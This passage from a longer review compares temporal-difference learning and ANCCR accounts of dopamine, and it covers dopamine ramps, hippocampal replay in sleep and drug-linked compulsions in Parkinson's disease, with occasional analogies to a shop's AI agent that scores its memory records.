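In temporal-difference learning, animals predict at each moment the rewards that should follow. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that when something important happens, animals instead search their memory for what came before it. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Vijay Namboodiri, who led the work, gives the example of a person who falls ill after eating at a new restaurant, traces the illness back to the restaurant, and only then predicts that eating there again would be a mistake.

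Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 50 drops of sugar water, 40 of them just after a tone. Looking forward, 40% of tones lead to sugar. Looking back, a tone preceded 80% of the drops. Bayes' rule converts one number into the other:

$$P(\text{sugar}\mid\text{tone}) = P(\text{tone}\mid\text{sugar}) \times \frac{P(\text{sugar})}{P(\text{tone})} = 0.8 \times \frac{50}{100} = 0.4$$

Searching backward is more practical because the mouse needs to look back only 50 times, whereas a forward learner has to track what follows every sight and sound. The actual model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), uses rates over continuous time to calculate whether the tone comes before sugar more often than expected by chance. In this account, dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to look for its cause.

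The two theories predict the same results for most classic experiments, including blocking. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ, and used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The table gives five of the tests.

| What the experimenters did | Standard temporal-difference prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result in mice |
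|---|---|---|---|
| Gave untrained mice sugar at random times, 12 seconds apart on average | Response to sugar falls slightly with experience | It rises | It rose |
| Lengthened the wait between tone and sugar from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Stopped giving sugar after the tone | Response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | It stays positive | It stayed positive |
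| Sometimes played a second tone before the sugar from the first had come | Dip at the second tone | Small rise | Small rise |
| Silenced dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the sugar | Mice do not learn | Mice learn more slowly | Every mouse learned |

The random sugar result is especially difficult to explain with the standard theory. A reward is most surprising the first time an animal gets it, so the dopamine response should be largest then. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so it is hard to argue that they needed time to learn that sugar was good.

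Jeong and colleagues also looked for the dopamine response to move from the reward back to the cue. In many versions of temporal-difference learning, the response should travel back through the waiting time in small steps, as value moved back along the rat's track from C to B to A. They saw the response to the cue grow, but no response travelling back through the waiting time. Amo and colleagues had reported a gradual shift the same year, so the two groups' recordings conflict on this point.

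Jeong and colleagues concede that their results count only against temporal-difference learning with conventional assumptions about states. The equation gives a value to each state but does not specify how a mouse divides a silent wait into states. A theorist can choose the division after seeing the data, which Jeong and colleagues argue makes the theory impossible to refute at present.

### Replies from the temporal-difference side

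Naoshige Uchida, whose Harvard laboratory produced much of the evidence for the standard theory, replied in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that Jeong and colleagues had tested only simple versions of temporal-difference learning. In a 2020 experiment from his laboratory, mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the experimenters sometimes teleported them. Dopamine rose briefly when teleporting moved a mouse closer to the reward and fell briefly when it moved the mouse further away. The term V(next) − V(now) predicts both changes, since value changes suddenly although no reward arrives. Jeong and colleagues had claimed that ANCCR reproduces the result, but Uchida ran their code and reported that its output did not match his data.

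Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, ran a more direct test in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue and then added extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less at the original cue, and the dopamine response to that cue fell. When a different cue came before the extra rewards, neither measure changed.

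Jeong and colleagues had already seen the dopamine response to the cue fall after unannounced extra rewards, and took it as support for ANCCR. Announced extra rewards separate the theories. In both conditions, the original cue comes before a smaller share of all rewards than before, so a learner that looks back from rewards to cues should link it less strongly to reward. Temporal-difference learning can explain the fall after unannounced rewards if the time between trials has its own value. If the cue is worth 0.9 and the waiting time before it is worth 0.1, the cue raises the value by 0.8. Unannounced rewards might lift the value of the waiting time to 0.4, and the same cue would then raise the value by only 0.5.

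This explanation relies on the freedom that Jeong and colleagues complained about, because Qian and colleagues had to find a suitable description of the time between trials. But they also used the temporal-difference rule to train recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, and the networks developed a similar description without having it built in. That makes the choice look less like one made just to fit the data. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), treats the study as support for the idea that prediction errors are calculated from what the animal believes is happening.

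*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, by Garr, Cheng and colleagues, describes an experiment in which rats learned that two cues led to different foods, and then also received one of the foods without any cue. The rats' approach weakened for the cue that had signalled that food. If free food only raised the value of waiting, approach should have weakened for both cues, so the rats must have kept track of which food was which.

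The latest evidence comes from a preprint that Uchida's laboratory posted in October 2025, which Mesa (2026) reports on in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Natural rewards activate many brain regions at once, so the researchers paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens of mice. Over time, a group of striatal cells called D1 medium spiny neurons responded more strongly to the odour, as they do when mice learn about a real reward.

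When the researchers stimulated these striatal cells, dopamine neurons first fired a burst and were then inhibited after a delay. This sequence performs the subtraction in the equation. If the striatal cells signal a value that jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, they excite the dopamine neurons immediately, and the delayed inhibition then cancels the excitation, leaving only a brief burst when the value rises. If the value drops back to 0, the excitation ends before the inhibition does, which produces a dip in firing. The relative strength of the two effects could also act as the discount factor γ, so excitation nine tenths as strong as the inhibition would correspond to a γ of 0.9.

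Dopamine neurons responded in this way even in mice that had learned nothing in the experiment, so the circuit seems to be ready before training. The finding begins to explain how a brain could do the calculation. Kauê Costa, who wasn't involved, told Mesa that the case would be stronger if stimulation changed the mice's choices, since the researchers had measured only facial expressions. Namboodiri said that the results do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves comparing the current state with the previous one. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal differences, or even on dopamine.

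The evidence on contingency and circuitry currently supports the standard theory better, while the growing dopamine response to random sugar better supports ANCCR. Joe Paton's group has repeated Namboodiri's experiments and says that prediction-error models can explain most of the data, but it had not published this work when The Transmitter's overview appeared. Namboodiri replied that no single version of the prediction-error model explains all the results.

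### Ramps before a predictable reward

In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the striatum climbs steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects. Prediction errors should not climb this way in a well-trained animal, because a large error late in the run would raise the values of the places just before it, and the error would shrink on later runs until the climb disappeared.

The teleport experiment counts against an early explanation that dopamine signals value itself. Value rises as the reward gets closer, so a mouse that was teleported closer to the reward and stayed there should have kept a higher level of dopamine. Instead, it showed a brief spike.

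A dual-process account from 2026 keeps the prediction error and adds a second source of value. The striatum stores learned values that change slowly. Another system, probably in the frontal cortex, has a map of the surroundings and can infer quickly that a place is three steps from sugar. In the proposed equation, the inferred value helps to set the target, but the old prediction comes from the stored value alone:

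$$\delta = r + \gamma\,[\,k\,V_{\text{inferred}}(\text{next}) + (1-k)\,V_{\text{stored}}(\text{next})\,] - V_{\text{stored}}(\text{now})$$

The number k sets how much the inferred value counts. Suppose a track has ten places and a reward of 1 at the end, with γ at 0.9 and k at 0.5. If the rat already knows where the sugar is but its stored values are still 0, the error is 0.19 when it enters the second place and climbs to 0.45 when it enters the last. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would give an error of 0 at all of these steps. This ramp fades as the stored values catch up.

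Dopamine ramps in mice fade over long training and return when experimenters swap the rewards at the two ends of a track. In rats, a reward at the end of one route makes the next ramp steeper even if the rat arrives by a different route, which is consistent with inference from a map. These findings are a weak test of the account because it was built around them. A stronger test would be to silence the path from the frontal cortex to the VTA, which the account predicts would abolish ramps.

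ANCCR instead explains ramps by how far back the animal's memory reaches compared with the length of a trial. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested this in mice in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, and Namboodiri counts the results in favour of his theory, ANCCR. Researchers therefore can't yet use ramps to decide between the two theories.

### Information without value

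Dopamine seems to teach more than the prediction error in the equation, which is a single number about value. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which an animal first meets stimulus A followed by B, with no reward, and later learns that B alone is followed by a reward. Dopamine neurons then respond to A, although A has never come before a reward. The animal must have learned that A leads to B before any reward was given.

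In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers switched on dopamine neurons in rats during three experiments of this kind, with and without reward. The rats linked the cues before the bursts to whatever came next, whether food or a cue with no value, but the cues themselves did not acquire value. This suggests a different reading of the blocking experiment, namely that the artificial burst taught the rats that the light meant sugar without making the light itself attractive.

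In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) reversed the usual order by presenting a cue after a reward. Rats can learn from this that the cue is linked to that particular reward and that it signals the reward's absence. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue, the rats learned neither. The cue had not become unpleasant or easier to ignore, so Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal rather than a value signal.

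Neurons also respond when a reward changes in type but not in value, according to Dudhabhate and Costa. Some theorists account for this by proposing that the brain learns many values in parallel, each for a different feature or type of reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think this can reconcile the theory with some of the findings, but that learning without any reward requires a different framework. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025), a review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, covers this kind of learning beyond value.

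Dopamine neurons differ in the sign of the error they signal. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* reports that some neurons in the rat VTA fire more when an expected reward fails to come and less when an unexpected one arrives. The rise in dopamine accompanied the rats' switch to a new attempt. In other rodent experiments, dopamine neurons responded to movements, threats or new stimuli.

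### Effects on behaviour in the moment

In the standard theory, dopamine changes behaviour only by changing learned values, so a prediction error affects only what the animal does later. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) analysed existing data, used modelling, and concluded that dopamine also acts on the response directly. In their model, the same prediction error both updates the learned value and makes the animal more likely to respond straight away.

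A rat that keeps running to an empty port while its dopamine neurons are stimulated may have learned to expect sugar, or the dopamine burst may just be pushing it to act. The tests that Steinberg and colleagues ran a day later, without stimulation, are therefore better evidence of learning. The lower decision thresholds in the human drug study look more like an effect on choosing than on learning.

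### What a single score update captures

The way the shop's agent updates a record's score reproduces two of the findings from monkeys. When a record with a score of 0 is followed by success, the error is 1. Once the score has reached 0.9, another success produces an error of only 0.1. A failure, which counts as −1, then produces an error of −1.9, a larger drop than for a record with a low score. The score cannot reproduce the shift of the dopamine response from reward to cue, because the whole task is treated as one step and no event within it can serve as a cue. If the agent finds the customer's lost order halfway through the task, it is much closer to success, like a mouse teleported up the corridor, but no score changes until the task ends. A value network trained by temporal differences would raise its estimate as soon as the agent found the order.

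The score doesn't reproduce blocking either, because the agent updates each record separately. ANCCR suggests one way to correct a useless record's score, which might help an agent even if the theory turns out to be wrong about dopamine. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds at 80% of all requests, and a useless record turns up at random. Its score tends towards 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which makes the record look useful even though 0.6 is also the agent's average over all requests. Subtracting that average would bring the record's score to 0. A record that turns up mainly in easy tasks would still score too high.

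The text of a record is the nearest counterpart to the links between events that rats learn. The text can state that a cracked kettle calls for a return label, while the score only measures how well things went when the model read the record. In the rat experiments, a burst of dopamine helped to create such links, but updating the score doesn't change the text. The update affects only which records the model will read next time, not the reply the agent has just sent.

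## Experiments on hippocampal replay, awake and asleep

In the example of the rat on the track, one backward replay carried credit from the sugar to the starting point because the calculation produced a new prediction error at each place. If a sleeping brain does the same, hippocampal replay must trigger error signals, presumably in dopamine neurons, and those signals must change what the animal does the next day. In awake rats, some reward-sensitive cells do respond to replay, but the response is much weaker during sleep. In the clearest case of a reward signal during sleep changing an animal's later choices, the signal was artificial.

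### How researchers detect replay

In 1978 John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel described bursts of fast oscillation that interrupt activity in the resting hippocampus. These bursts, called ripples, last about a tenth of a second or less, and hippocampal cells fire much more during them. According to the 2018 review *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, researchers first linked ripples to experience about a decade later, when they found that the place cells an animal had used while exploring were the most likely to fire again in its sleep. Wilson and McNaughton then recorded 50 to 100 place cells at once and found that pairs of cells that fired together during exploration also tended to fire together in the sleep that followed.

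Newer methods work out which place the cells represent in each slice of a ripple. While the rat runs, researchers measure how fast each cell fires at each place. They then turn the relationship around with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{place}\mid\text{spikes}) \propto P(\text{spikes}\mid\text{place})\,P(\text{place})$$

Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second at the feeder and twice a second at the start of the track, and it fires once in a 25-millisecond window. If spikes occur at random at those rates, and the two places are equally likely beforehand, there is an 86% chance that the activity represents the feeder. Combining dozens of cells makes the estimate much more precise.

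A ripple counts as replay if the estimates from successive slices trace a path along the track better than randomly shuffled versions of the same data. Gomperts, Kloosterman and Wilson (2015), in *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience*, checked their decoder on running rats, where its median error was 8.3 cm. They found replay of the task in only about a quarter of the ripples that occurred while the rats paused between runs (1,107 out of 4,645), and in 16% of those during slow-wave sleep. The other ripples may have represented other places, or nothing that a decoder could recognise. Many experiments count ripples because they are easier to detect than replay, but a ripple is only a rough marker of replay.

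### Interrupting and strengthening ripples

Ripples matter for memory. Kleinman and Foster (2025), in *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, cite experiments in which interrupting ripples disrupted the learning of a spatial task and lengthening them improved it. The effect of an interruption seems to depend on when it happens. Gomperts and colleagues cite work that links ripples during waking pauses to performance within a session, and ripples during the sleep-rich period afterwards to learning from one session to the next.

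Learning about reward also increases ripples in later sleep. *Hippocampal Sharp Wave/Ripples during Sleep for Consolidation of Associative Memory* describes an experiment in which some rats learned which places in a maze held food, while others found food at random places. Ripples became more frequent in both groups after the early sessions. After the fourth session, they returned to normal in the rats with random food but increased further in the rats that were learning where to find it. Food and exploration alone therefore cannot account for the whole increase.

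*Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* reports an experiment on sleeping people with electrodes deep in their brains. Researchers stimulated the prefrontal cortex in time with slow waves in the region that includes the hippocampus. Ripples became better coordinated with rhythms in the cortex, and the participants later recognised what they had learned more accurately. The same stimulation without the precise timing didn't help, and sometimes made things worse. Rasch (2018), in *Let's replay*, discusses an experiment in which odours reactivated patterns of brain activity during sleep and memory was better the next day. He suggests that replay may provide extra "relearning trials", which is close to what a replay buffer provides for an AI system.

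None of these interventions isolates credit assignment. An animal that loses its ripples may forget where the corridors lead, and it will then find less food even if its learned values are intact. To test whether replay assigns credit, experimenters have to measure reward signals during replay.

### Reward cells during replay in awake rats

Gomperts and colleagues recorded simultaneously from the hippocampus and the VTA of five rats. Three rats did a memory task in a maze. A barrier first forced them to one side for food, and they then had to choose the opposite side at the other end. The other two rats ran along a straight track. The researchers distinguished 499 hippocampal cells and 84 VTA cells in the recordings. Of the VTA cells, 47 changed their firing as the rat approached or received food. Most of these 47 had the broad electrical pulses common in dopamine neurons, but pulse shape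 cannot prove that a cell releases dopamine.

Twenty of the 84 VTA cells changed their firing around ripples, 13 upward and 7 downward. Of these twenty, 17 responded to reward. Gomperts and colleagues measured the change relative to each cell's baseline rate. In the reward cells it averaged 0.28 when the ripple contained replay and 0.15 when it did not, while other VTA cells averaged 0.11 in both cases. Ripples with replay also contain more hippocampal activity, which might have produced the difference on its own. When the researchers compared ripples with equal numbers of hippocampal spikes, the gap narrowed to 0.28 against 0.19 but remained statistically significant. The effect was just as large six seconds or more after the rats reached the food, so it did not depend on their eating.

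The reward cells also responded to which places the hippocampus replayed, though only slightly. Activity in the VTA followed the ripple by about 84 milliseconds, a delay the analysis allowed for. Food sites made up 45.1% of the replayed positions. Their share was 2.2 percentage points higher when reward cells fired, a barely statistically significant difference. The excess was no larger before correct choices than before errors.

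These responses may not have been prediction errors. VTA cells tended to respond to ripples as they did when the rat got food, firing more at both or less at both. Gomperts and colleagues suggest that the VTA replays its reward-related activity together with the hippocampus. That could strengthen the memory of a rewarded place, but temporal-difference learning also needs a new prediction error calculated for each replayed place.

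The coordination weakened when the rats later slept. The average change in the reward cells at ripples fell from 0.21 across all ripples in waking pauses to 0.10 in slow-wave sleep. Most of the remaining changes were decreases, with 30 of 39 reward cells firing less at ripples. The cells were also less active in stretches of sleep that contained many ripples, and in stretches where the hippocampus represented the recent task more clearly. They fired 4.11 times a second when the representation was clearer and 4.83 times a second when it was weaker.

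This finding is the most direct evidence against dopamine neurons assigning credit by responding to replay in slow-wave sleep. The same cells had coordinated with replay shortly before, when the rats were awake. The rats already knew the task, which might have left no errors for replay to spread, but that would not explain the earlier coordination. Gomperts and colleagues conclude that the sleeping brain may evaluate its experiences without the VTA's prediction errors. But their rats learned about food at known places, and the result may not extend to other kinds of learning or to the first night after a surprise.

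### Silencing dopamine neurons

Recordings don't establish whether replay depends on dopamine. Kleinman and Foster used a virus to give dopamine neurons in the VTA of four male rats an artificial receptor, so that injecting the drug CNO would quieten those neurons. Three control rats received a virus without the receptor. All the rats ran back and forth on a straight track and drank liquid chocolate at both ends. After 10 to 20 laps, the experimenters quadrupled the chocolate at one end without warning. Later they made the amounts equal again.

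With working dopamine neurons, ripples became much more frequent at the improved end of the track and tended to become rarer at the other. When the neurons were quietened on an unfamiliar track, ripples became more frequent at both ends. This increase began at the improved end and spread to the other over successive laps, and by the middle of the phase the two ends no longer differed reliably.

Reverse replay followed a similar pattern. On a new track with working dopamine neurons, its rate at the improved end rose about sixfold, from 0.0019 to 0.0121 events per second. With the neurons silenced, the rate there roughly doubled, from 0.0053 to 0.0116. It also rose at the unchanged end, from 0.0173 to 0.0249, but that increase could be due to chance. Forward replay did not change consistently in any condition. On familiar tracks, silencing the VTA had no discernible effect on replay.

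In another experiment on a familiar track, the amount of chocolate at one end varied from nothing to 0.8 ml. The ripple rate depended mainly on the current amount, but it was slightly higher if the previous amount had been small, as a prediction error would be. Quietening the VTA made no difference, so the signal must have come from elsewhere. Kleinman and Foster suggest the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that probably supplies most of the dopamine in the part of the hippocampus they recorded from.

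Reviewers raised several doubts in comments that eLife published with Kleinman and Foster's paper. One questioned whether such small effects would hold up in more rats, and felt that the experiment with varying amounts, which had only two rats with the receptor, was more like pilot data. Kleinman and Foster never measured whether the drug had quietened the VTA. They replied that the receptor had cut firing to around 60% of normal in other brain areas, and that they expected a partial effect. The drug's dose and timing also varied. The result on new tracks is therefore promising rather than established, and the lack of an effect on familiar tracks could partly be due to incomplete silencing.

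Even if the finding holds, it concerns how dopamine affects replay. For replay to assign credit through dopamine, replaying a place must also influence a dopamine signal that changes that place's value.

In an earlier experiment from 2014, which Gomperts and colleagues cite, researchers used light to switch on dopamine neurons in mice while the mice explored new places. They then measured whether cells that had fired together during exploration fired together again in ripples during the rest and sleep that followed. Bursts of stimulation strengthened this reactivation. The same number of light pulses spaced evenly had only a weak effect. A drug that blocks one family of dopamine receptors removed the effect of the bursts. In a maze, stimulation didn't help mice find food any faster during 20 trials. An hour later, though, mice without stimulation had begun to take longer routes again, while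 the stimulated mice still took short ones. Dopamine seems to have marked the day's experiences for preservation, which need not involve any prediction error during sleep.

### Dopamine and reward signals during sleep

In 2015 Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues supplied a reward signal to sleeping mice. Each time a particular place cell fired, the researchers stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that animals will work to have stimulated. After waking, the mice headed for the place that the cell represented. Gomperts and colleagues wrote that the stimulation had a "powerful influence" on behaviour after sleep.

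This is strong evidence that a sleeping brain can attach value to a replayed place. The mice had not received a reward there while awake, so their preference for it came from what happened during sleep. But an electrode delivered the reward signal, so the brain did not have to produce one. The electrode also rewarded only one place, and a test of credit assignment would have to check whether value spreads from there to the places that lead to it.

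Some natural activity in sleep looks suited to linking places with rewards. Lansink, Goltstein and colleagues (2009) recorded the joint reactivation that Kumaran and colleagues cite, in which the hippocampus leads the ventral striatum, in rats (*Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information*). Because the reward cells in the VTA are relatively quiet during the same stage of sleep, Gomperts and colleagues propose that dopamine links activity in different regions while the animal is awake, and that sleep then consolidates the linked memories. If so, much of the credit assignment would happen before the animal falls asleep.

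The VTA, however, still shows some activity during sleep. Valdes and colleagues (2015) report in *Offline reactivation of experience-dependent neuronal firing patterns* that patterns of VTA activity from an earlier experience return when rats are offline. Patterns from mildly unpleasant experiences returned more often than those from pleasant ones. This does not fit a process that only strengthens routes to reward, but it could fit one that learns from both good and bad outcomes.

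Two experiments on non-REM sleep, which includes slow-wave sleep and the lighter stages before it, seem to conflict. In *Natural VTA activity during NREM sleep influences future exploratory behavior*, Harris, Kollo and colleagues (2022) disrupted VTA activity during non-REM sleep. The animals later explored less and preferred what was familiar, but the disruption had no direct effect on learning or memory. Disrupting the VTA during REM sleep, when its cells are most active, had no such effect.

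Bibi Alika Sulaman and colleagues, however, found that dopamine plays a role in remembering a skill. According to the University of Michigan's *Night shift* (2025), some midbrain dopamine neurons become more active in non-REM sleep after an animal learns new movements. Their activity coincides with sleep spindles, short bursts of rhythmic brain waves that accompany consolidation, and helps make the movements more precise. The announcement gives neither the species nor the size of the effect, so the result is hard to compare with Gomperts and colleagues' recordings. Both results can be right if different dopamine neurons serve different kinds of memory. A surge that strengthens the whole of a practised movement would also aid consolidation without assigning credit to any particular part of it.

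Silencing dopamine neurons at night is a difficult way to settle this, because these neurons also help control waking. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Brief disruption of activity in a subset of dopaminergic neurons during consolidation*, found that such a disruption in fruit flies damaged long-term memory by breaking up sleep. An experimenter who saw only the memory loss might wrongly conclude that the neurons had been providing a teaching signal during replay.

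### Reward and memory in sleeping people

In *Reward biases spontaneous neural reactivation during sleep*, Sterpenich, van Schie and colleagues (2021) used two rigged games to test whether reward affects what the human brain reactivates. Volunteers in a scanner alternated between finding a particular face from clues and finding the way out of a maze. Near the end, each person won one game, and the experimenters made the other unsolvable. They chose the winning game at random so that neither the faces nor the maze could account for the result. The volunteers believed they had won through their own skill.

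The volunteers then slept in the scanner, and 13 of them reached sustained deep sleep. A program trained to recognise the brain pattern of each game estimated how strongly each pattern appeared in every scan. In light sleep, neither game's pattern was more likely to appear than the other. In deep sleep, the pattern of the game the person had won was more likely to appear, and activity in both the hippocampus and the VTA rose and fell with it.

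The VTA result appears to conflict with the rat recordings, in which reward cells mostly fired less during ripples, but the two methods measure very different things. A scan cannot separate dopamine neurons from their neighbours, detect a single ripple, or show whether the hippocampus or the VTA became active first. It also cannot detect the order of places in replay, which matters for credit assignment.

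Two days later, people remembered the game they had won no better than the other one. Those with stronger activity in a game's network during deep sleep remembered that game better, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.73, but correlations from 13 people are imprecise and do not establish the cause. Sterpenich and colleagues note that their design was poorly suited to testing memory because it interrupted the night's sleep. Their experiment links reward to reactivation and reactivation to memory, but does not show that reward improved memory through sleep.

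Other experiments on human memory disagree about whether sleep favours rewarded memories. Igloi, Gaggioni and colleagues (2015), in *A nap to recap or how reward regulates hippocampal-prefrontal memory networks*, found that sleep after learning favoured rewarded memories that people had learned well, in tests three months later. *To Sleep, to Strive, or Both* reports that sleep and reward each improved memory in tests 12 or 24 hours after learning, but the advantage of rewarded over unrewarded items was almost the same in people who slept and people who stayed awake. A bias towards reward might take longer to appear, or might depend on how well people learned the material.

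Drugs provide a more direct test of dopamine's role in this. In 2014 Gordon Feld and colleagues gave people a drug that activates D2 dopamine receptors during sleep. Valdes and colleagues report that the drug removed the memory advantage that highly rewarded items otherwise had. A drug that acts all night cannot select particular memories, and if it strengthens all of them, rewarded items lose their advantage. The result therefore suggests that the advantage normally depends on a selective dopamine signal. The drug may also have changed sleep itself, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

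L-dopa also alters sleep. The paper *L-DOPA increases slow-wave sleep duration and selectively modulates memory persistence* proposes that, in older adults, dopamine after learning helps to select memories by speeding up the forgetting of weak ones. In *Dopamine-dependent prefrontal reactivations explain long-term benefit of fear extinction*, people took L-dopa after learning that something was no longer dangerous. The drug increased the reactivation of one pattern in the prefrontal cortex but not of the control patterns, and this increase accounted for the drug's effect on fear at a later test. This is some of the best human evidence that dopamine after an experience can act through reactivation, though it concerns the prefrontal cortex rather than hippocampal replay.

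Replay in people can also differ from what they experienced. In 2019 Yunzhe Liu and colleagues taught volunteers a rule for ordering objects, then showed them new objects in a scrambled order. While the volunteers rested awake, their brain activity ran quickly through the new objects in the order the rule implied, and the direction reversed after a reward. Such replay could let the brain pass credit along a route it has worked out but never taken, or give credit to the wrong event if it has learned the wrong rule. Because the volunteers were awake, the experiment does not establish that sleeping people do the same.

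### The steps of the sleep claim

The claim that sleep replay and dopamine together assign credit combines several smaller ones, and the evidence for them comes from different species.

| Step | Evidence in animals | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep reactivates particular recent experiences | Strong in rats and mice, from recordings of single cells | Moderate; scans detect the pattern of a game but not its sequence |
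| Activity around ripples in sleep helps memory | Strong in rats, whose memory suffers when researchers interrupt ripples | Moderate; well-timed stimulation improves recognition |
| Reward or dopamine while awake affects what the brain reactivates later | Good in mice and rats | One small experiment with 13 sleepers |
| Dopamine neurons signal errors in response to sleep replay | Weak; reward cells in rats mostly fire less at ripples | VTA activity follows the rewarded pattern, but scans cannot identify an error |
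| A reward signal during sleep changes later choices | Shown in mice with artificial stimulation | Not shown |
| The brain's own dopamine carries credit back along a replayed route in sleep | Not shown | Not shown |

To establish the last step, an experimenter could let an animal find an unexpected reward at the end of a long route, then silence its dopamine neurons only during sleep replay of that route, without waking it. If the claim is right, the animal should still know the route the next day, but the start of the route should have gained less value. Silencing the same neurons between replays would be a control. Researchers are still working on simpler questions. In a poster abstract for a 2026 conference, *Dopaminergic modulation of selection and reactivation of hippocampal spatial representations*, a team at the Paris Brain Institute says it is unresolved how natural dopamine release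 relates to which memories are selected for reactivation. The team is measuring both in mice as the location of a reward shifts.

### Rival accounts of what replay does

Researchers who think that replay updates values rely mostly on evidence from waking replay. Mattar and Daw's theory predicts that a surprising reward will set off reverse replay, and reverse replay does become more common where a reward has increased. Kleinman and Foster describe how reverse replay could assign credit without a new prediction error at every place. Dopamine rises when the rat finds food and then fades, while reverse replay moves from the food towards the start. If dopamine falls by a fifth with each place replayed, the place nearest the food is replayed at the full dopamine level, the one before it at 80% and the one before that at 64%. A single replay then produces values that decline with distance from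 the food, much as an eligibility trace does.

Gomperts and colleagues' data only partly support this mechanism. The reward cells they recorded fired more for food sites in replay that started at the rat's position and moved away, as the mechanism would suggest. But this bias towards food sites was equally strong in forward and reverse replay, and the preference for outward replay was reliable in the memory task and not on the straight track.

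If replay is for planning, it should run ahead to places the animal is about to visit. Kleinman and Foster cite experiments in which replay tended to run towards goals. Planning is a natural explanation for forward replay just before a run, but it explains replay in sleep less easily, since a sleeping animal has no immediate choice to make. Planning also does not require any stored value to change.

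A third possibility is that replay preserves memories that would otherwise fade. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues tested this in rats whose rewarded location kept changing. The places the rats replayed while awake did not predict where they went next. Replay favoured places that had been rewarding earlier and places they had not visited recently. The replay of neglected places is hard to explain if replay guides the next choice, but it is expected if replay maintains stored memories. Reward still had some influence, so replay may preserve some memories more than others. A value-updating account could also explain part of the result if the rats expected to need the replayed places again.

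These accounts can each be right about some replay. The brain might update values just after a reward, plan just before a run, and preserve or reorganise memories in sleep. On present evidence, that division fits the VTA recordings better than a single process of credit assignment that continues through the night. It also resembles the routine of the shop's agent, which changes its scores when a task ends and rewrites its records when no customers are writing. Replaying old conversations at night to recalculate their scores might help the agent, but the sleep experiments give little reason to expect it. Gillespie and colleagues' findings in rats suggest that the agent could instead revisit records it has not used for a long time, whatever their scores, before letting them fade.

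## Patients with altered dopamine or damaged memory

Illness and drugs sometimes change one part of the human system and leave the rest mostly working. Addictive drugs and treatments for Parkinson's disease both alter dopamine signals, and damage to the hippocampus causes amnesia. Researchers cannot silence a volunteer's dopamine neurons for a night, as they can a rat's, but they can study these patients to find out whether memories, learned values and human values can change separately.

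### Compulsions in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, which makes movement slow and stiff. Patients can take L-dopa or a dopamine agonist, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call an impulse-control disorder. In the DOMINION study, published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients. MDedge, a medical news outlet, gave these rates when the team first presented the results at a conference:

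| Current disorder | Patients on an agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

DOMINION counted the disorders patients had at one point in time. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among patients with no disorder at the start, they estimated that 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. The second figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4.8% to 30%, because only 55 of the 411 had never taken an agonist. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders. L-dopa was not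 strongly linked to them.

The rates also depend heavily on how researchers count cases. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*, confirmed possible cases with a specialist's interview and found disorders in 9 of 217 patients in Shanghai (about 4%). In Brazil, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026) reports symptoms in 42 of 90 patients who filled in a questionnaire. Comparisons within one study are therefore more useful than any single rate. In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found rates of 15.4% with agonists and 6.9% without, close to the DOMINION figures.

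Doctors and patients decided who took agonists in these studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affect risk. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, which should make the groups alike in other ways. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* lists younger age, depression, family history and certain personality traits among the other risk factors. Suppose that 20% of younger patients and 4% of older ones develop a disorder whatever they take. If 80% of agonist users are young, but only 20% of other patients are, the two groups will have rates of 17% and 7%. These rates match the DOMINION figures, even though the drug has no effect in this example. The real imbalance in age is unlikely to be so extreme, and statisticians can correct for it, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

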